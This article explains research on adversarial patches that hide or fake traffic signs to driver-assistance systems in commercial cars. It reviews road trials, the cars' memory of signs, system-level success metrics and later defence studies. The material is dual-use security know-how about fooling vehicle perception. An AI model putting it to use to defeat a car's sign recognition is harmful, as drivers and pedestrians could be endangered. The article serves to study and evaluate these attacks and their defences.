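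The trials took place on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, with the signs positioned as American traffic law requires. Each car started about 50 metres away and approached at 5 mph, the limit on the roof. An attack on a stop sign succeeded if the dashboard did not display the sign before the car passed it. For speed limit signs, the team checked the dashboard as the car passed, because these cars show a new limit only then.

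| Car and function | Clean sign displayed | Attacks that worked | Sign remembered after 60 seconds out of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 3 of 3 runs | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 3 of 3 runs | 0 of 6 | Yes |

The two successful attacks, RP2 made on Faster R-CNN and SIB made on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The other 28 combinations failed every time, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The same two methods had no effect on C2's speed-limit function or C1's stop-sign function. An attack that works in every run on one product can therefore fail on another, or on a different function of the same car.

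Published transfer rates were a poor guide to these results. The original papers reported 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE. FTE had fooled a commercial car in its original paper but failed in all ten combinations here, while RP2, which had the lowest published rate, succeeded against C2. The three published rates average 51.6%, nearly eight times the 6.67% on the cars. However, the published rates are frame-level, so the two figures differ in both the software tested and the definition of success.

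Three runs per combination is also very few. An attack that failed in all three could still have a true success rate of up to 63% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The results table has no plain-patch control for the two successes on C2.

### A sign that stays in memory

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that the cars kept signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove past the place where the sign had been.

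C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory after it was removed in every trial. C2 displayed the stop sign until it passed the empty spot, and all three cars displayed the speed limit as they passed, as if the sign were still there. The team calls this spatial memorisation. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds, but these systems keep the sign's type and position until the car has passed that position. One second of viewing, the shortest time the team tested, was enough.

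This makes sense for a driver, since a lorry can block a sign just before the car reaches it. But it also means that an attack meant to hide a sign can fail if the system detects the sign even briefly at any point on the approach.

Memory can't explain all the failed attacks. C1 dropped the stop sign from memory within 20 seconds in every trial, yet all six attacks on it failed, while C2 kept stop signs in memory and was the only car on which attacks succeeded. If memory were the main protection, attacks should have succeeded on C1 and failed on C2. Perhaps the patches didn't transfer to C1's detector. The evidence from Wang, Xie and colleagues supports only their claim that spatial memorisation is "one potential major factor".

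### Why hiding is harder than creating

Suppose a car takes 20 pictures of a stop sign on its approach, and a single detection is enough to store the sign. A hiding patch works in 90% of the pictures, independently. The chance that it works in all 20 is

$$0.9^{20}\approx 0.12$$

Now take a creation patch that makes the detector report a false stop sign in only 10% of the pictures. The chance that this happens at least once is

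$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$$

The hiding patch scores nine times as high as the creation patch in a frame-level test. But on the dashboard, the hiding patch succeeds 12% of the time, compared with 88% for the creation patch.

Attack success depends as much on the rule for storing a detected sign as on the memory itself, and only the manufacturers know the rules their systems use. If a system stores a sign only after three detections in a row, the creation patch succeeds in less than 2% of approaches and the hiding patch in more than 98%.

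### The system-level metrics

Wang, Xie and colleagues turned this reasoning into two scores that researchers can calculate without a commercial car. SysHA is for hiding attacks and SysAA for creation attacks, which they call appearing attacks:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(f_i^{\text{HA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}},\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-f_i^{\text{AA}}\big)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

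Here d is the distance at which the detector starts detecting a clean sign, divided into n equal ranges, and f_i is the attack's frame-level success rate in range i. The car's speed is v, and t is the shortest viewing time in which the system can store a sign. The car travels vt metres in that time, so the system has d/(vt) chances to store the sign during the approach, or d/(nvt) in each range. A hiding attack has to succeed every time, while a creation attack only has to succeed once.

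The team's RP2 results on YOLO v2 show how the hiding formula works. In six 5-metre ranges, from nearest to farthest, the printed patch succeeded in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames, an average of 56.8%. At 10 metres per second (about 22 mph), with t at half a second, the car has one chance per range and the exponent is 1:

$$0.418\times0.100\times0.238\times0.654\times0.999\times1\approx 0.0065$$

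The predicted success rate is 0.65%. If t is one second, the exponent is one half and the prediction rises to 8%. Since nobody outside the companies knows t, Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged the score over 20 values of t from 0.05 to 1 second and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

These are their results for printed signs outdoors. The black-box figures are averages over six detectors.

| Attack | Test | Frame-level rate | System-level score |
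|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, hiding | White-box | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB, hiding | White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE, hiding | White-box | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| RP2, hiding | Black-box | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB, hiding | Black-box | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE, hiding | Black-box | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| SIB, creation | White-box | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| SIB, creation | Black-box | 31.7% | 64.2% |

In the white-box test, SIB's hiding attack has three times the frame-level success rate of its creation attack but only about half the system-level score. If the product has this kind of memory, a frame-level benchmark would rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

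RP2 and FTE have higher frame-level rates in the white-box test but higher system-level scores in the black-box test. A low rate in any one range sharply reduces the system-level score, and white-box RP2 had a rate of only 10% between 5 and 10 metres. Its six rates are identical to those in the 2023 study, where YOLO v2 found no clean signs beyond 20 metres, so its frame-level average of 56.8% is again too high. SysHA avoids this problem because multiplying by a rate of 100% leaves the score unchanged.

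An improvement can also look smaller under these metrics. Zhao and colleagues proposed using separate parts of a pattern for near and far views. Adding this to an RP2 creation attack raised the average frame-level rate from 67.6% to 82.8%. SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already put a false sign in memory nearly every time.

### How large the gap can get

The paper's most striking numbers are calculated from its formulas, not measured on cars. If there are five chances to store a sign and the frame-level rate is 50% at each one, SysHA is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, and SysAA is 96.9%, a gap of 93.8 points between hiding and creation. Each differs from the frame-level rate by 46.9 points, hence the claim that frame-level scores can be wrong by about 50 points.

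Wang, Xie and colleagues describe that gap as 93.8 points or more, but 93.8 points is the largest gap possible with five chances. With two chances, the largest gap is 50 points. With five chances and a frame-level rate of 90%, the gap is 41 points, and it is zero for an attack that always works.

Two simplifications make the scores rough. The formulas treat the success rate for single frames as the rate for a whole storage period, although a second of video contains about 20 frames and the system may need several successful ones. They also multiply the rates as if success in one range were independent of success in the next, but a patch that prints well and suits the lighting that day will tend to work in several ranges on the same approach. The true rate for RP2 in the worked example could therefore be anywhere up to 10%, the rate in its weakest range.

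The scores have not been properly tested against the cars either. Wang, Xie and colleagues find the average black-box SysHA of 12.6% similar to the 6.67% measured on the road. But they calculated SysHA for 25 to 35 mph and drove the cars at 5 mph, which gave the cars more chances to store the sign. With t at one second and the average black-box rates, the formula gives about two successes in a million approaches at 5 mph, yet two of the six attacks on C2's stop-sign function worked every time. C2's detector must have been far easier to fool than the six academic ones, or its storage rule must differ from the one in the model. The trials may also have underrated hiding attacks, because a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

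### Later tests

The prediction that false signs are easier has since gained some support from *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the four-car study. Its attack, DiffSign, uses an image generator to make pictures that detectors recognize as signs. The researchers drove two commercial cars past the printed pictures, ten times per scenario, and moved each car away between runs to clear its memory. One car displayed a false 5 km/h limit and the other a false "Children Crossing" sign, with an overall success rate of 97%.

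No hiding attack was tested in the same trial, so part of the difference from 6.67% may come from a better attack or from cars that were easier to fool. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought DiffSign's pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90% for genuine signs.

Making a car show a false sign on its dashboard is also easier than making it stop for one. When Ma, Wang and colleagues tested creation attacks on a simulated car, DiffSign made it stop in all ten runs and SIB in none. The detector recognised DiffSign from 30 metres but SIB only from about 15, too late to affect the car's decision. Yet SIB's creation attack had a white-box SysAA of 87.6%. The score can therefore badly overstate the effect on braking, though it suits a display that needs only one detection at any distance.

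Other recent work measures the car's behaviour directly, with mixed results:

- *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that older stop-sign attacks delayed a simulated car's braking until it passed the sign. The detection rate for the clean sign was only 75%, so this system had little margin to begin with.
- In *Dynamic Deception*, several patches that often produced a false stop sign at model level did not make the simulated car stop, and the paper leaves the reason open.
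- *RACF* (2026) ran stop-sign trials on a real vehicle platform and counted late braking as a failure. The attack began only after the detector had found the sign reliably. On C2, the sign would already have been in memory.

Timing also affects defences. *AdROD* (2026) tests a simulated car that must confirm a stop sign over three frames before it brakes. One version of the paper's defence switches on only after the tracked sign has been missing for several frames. This delay uses up braking distance, and at high speed the car may capture too few frames of the sign for the defence to start. A defence that restores most detections in separate photographs could therefore still act too late on the road.

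*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 simulation as a reason to test complete systems on hardware. None of these studies repeats the hiding attacks on C1 to C4 or on other production cars.

### What an image benchmark would need

Better rendering can't close this gap. Suppose a benchmark rendered patches so accurately that every image matched a photograph of the printed patch, and it reported an attack success rate of 39%, about what REAP-S gives for the small patch on Faster R-CNN. A patch could get that score by hiding 39% of signs from every distance and never hiding the rest, in which case it would defeat a car with spatial memorisation at 39% of signs. It could also get that score by hiding every sign in a random 39% of views. If the car then had five chances to store each sign, the patch would have to hide the sign all five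 times, and would succeed at 0.39⁵, or about 0.9%, of signs.

A tester needs results for the same sign along a whole approach, which REAP can't supply because it uses single photographs. AdvScene can render the approach, but not reliably beyond 3 metres. Filming a printed sign from a moving car is still the most direct way to get these results. The tester should report the success rate for each distance range and the longest run of frames in which the attack fails, because the car may store the sign if the attack fails for long enough.

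Testers have to guess the rules a commercial system follows, because its software is closed. Wang, Xie and colleagues could see only the dashboards of the four cars they tested, C1 to C4, so they could not tell whether a failed attack had never fooled the detector or had fooled it too briefly. They reported the successful attacks to C2's manufacturer, and an update may since have changed how the car responds. Their estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023 is too confident. It counts all sales of five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four, and cars of the same brand can run different software.
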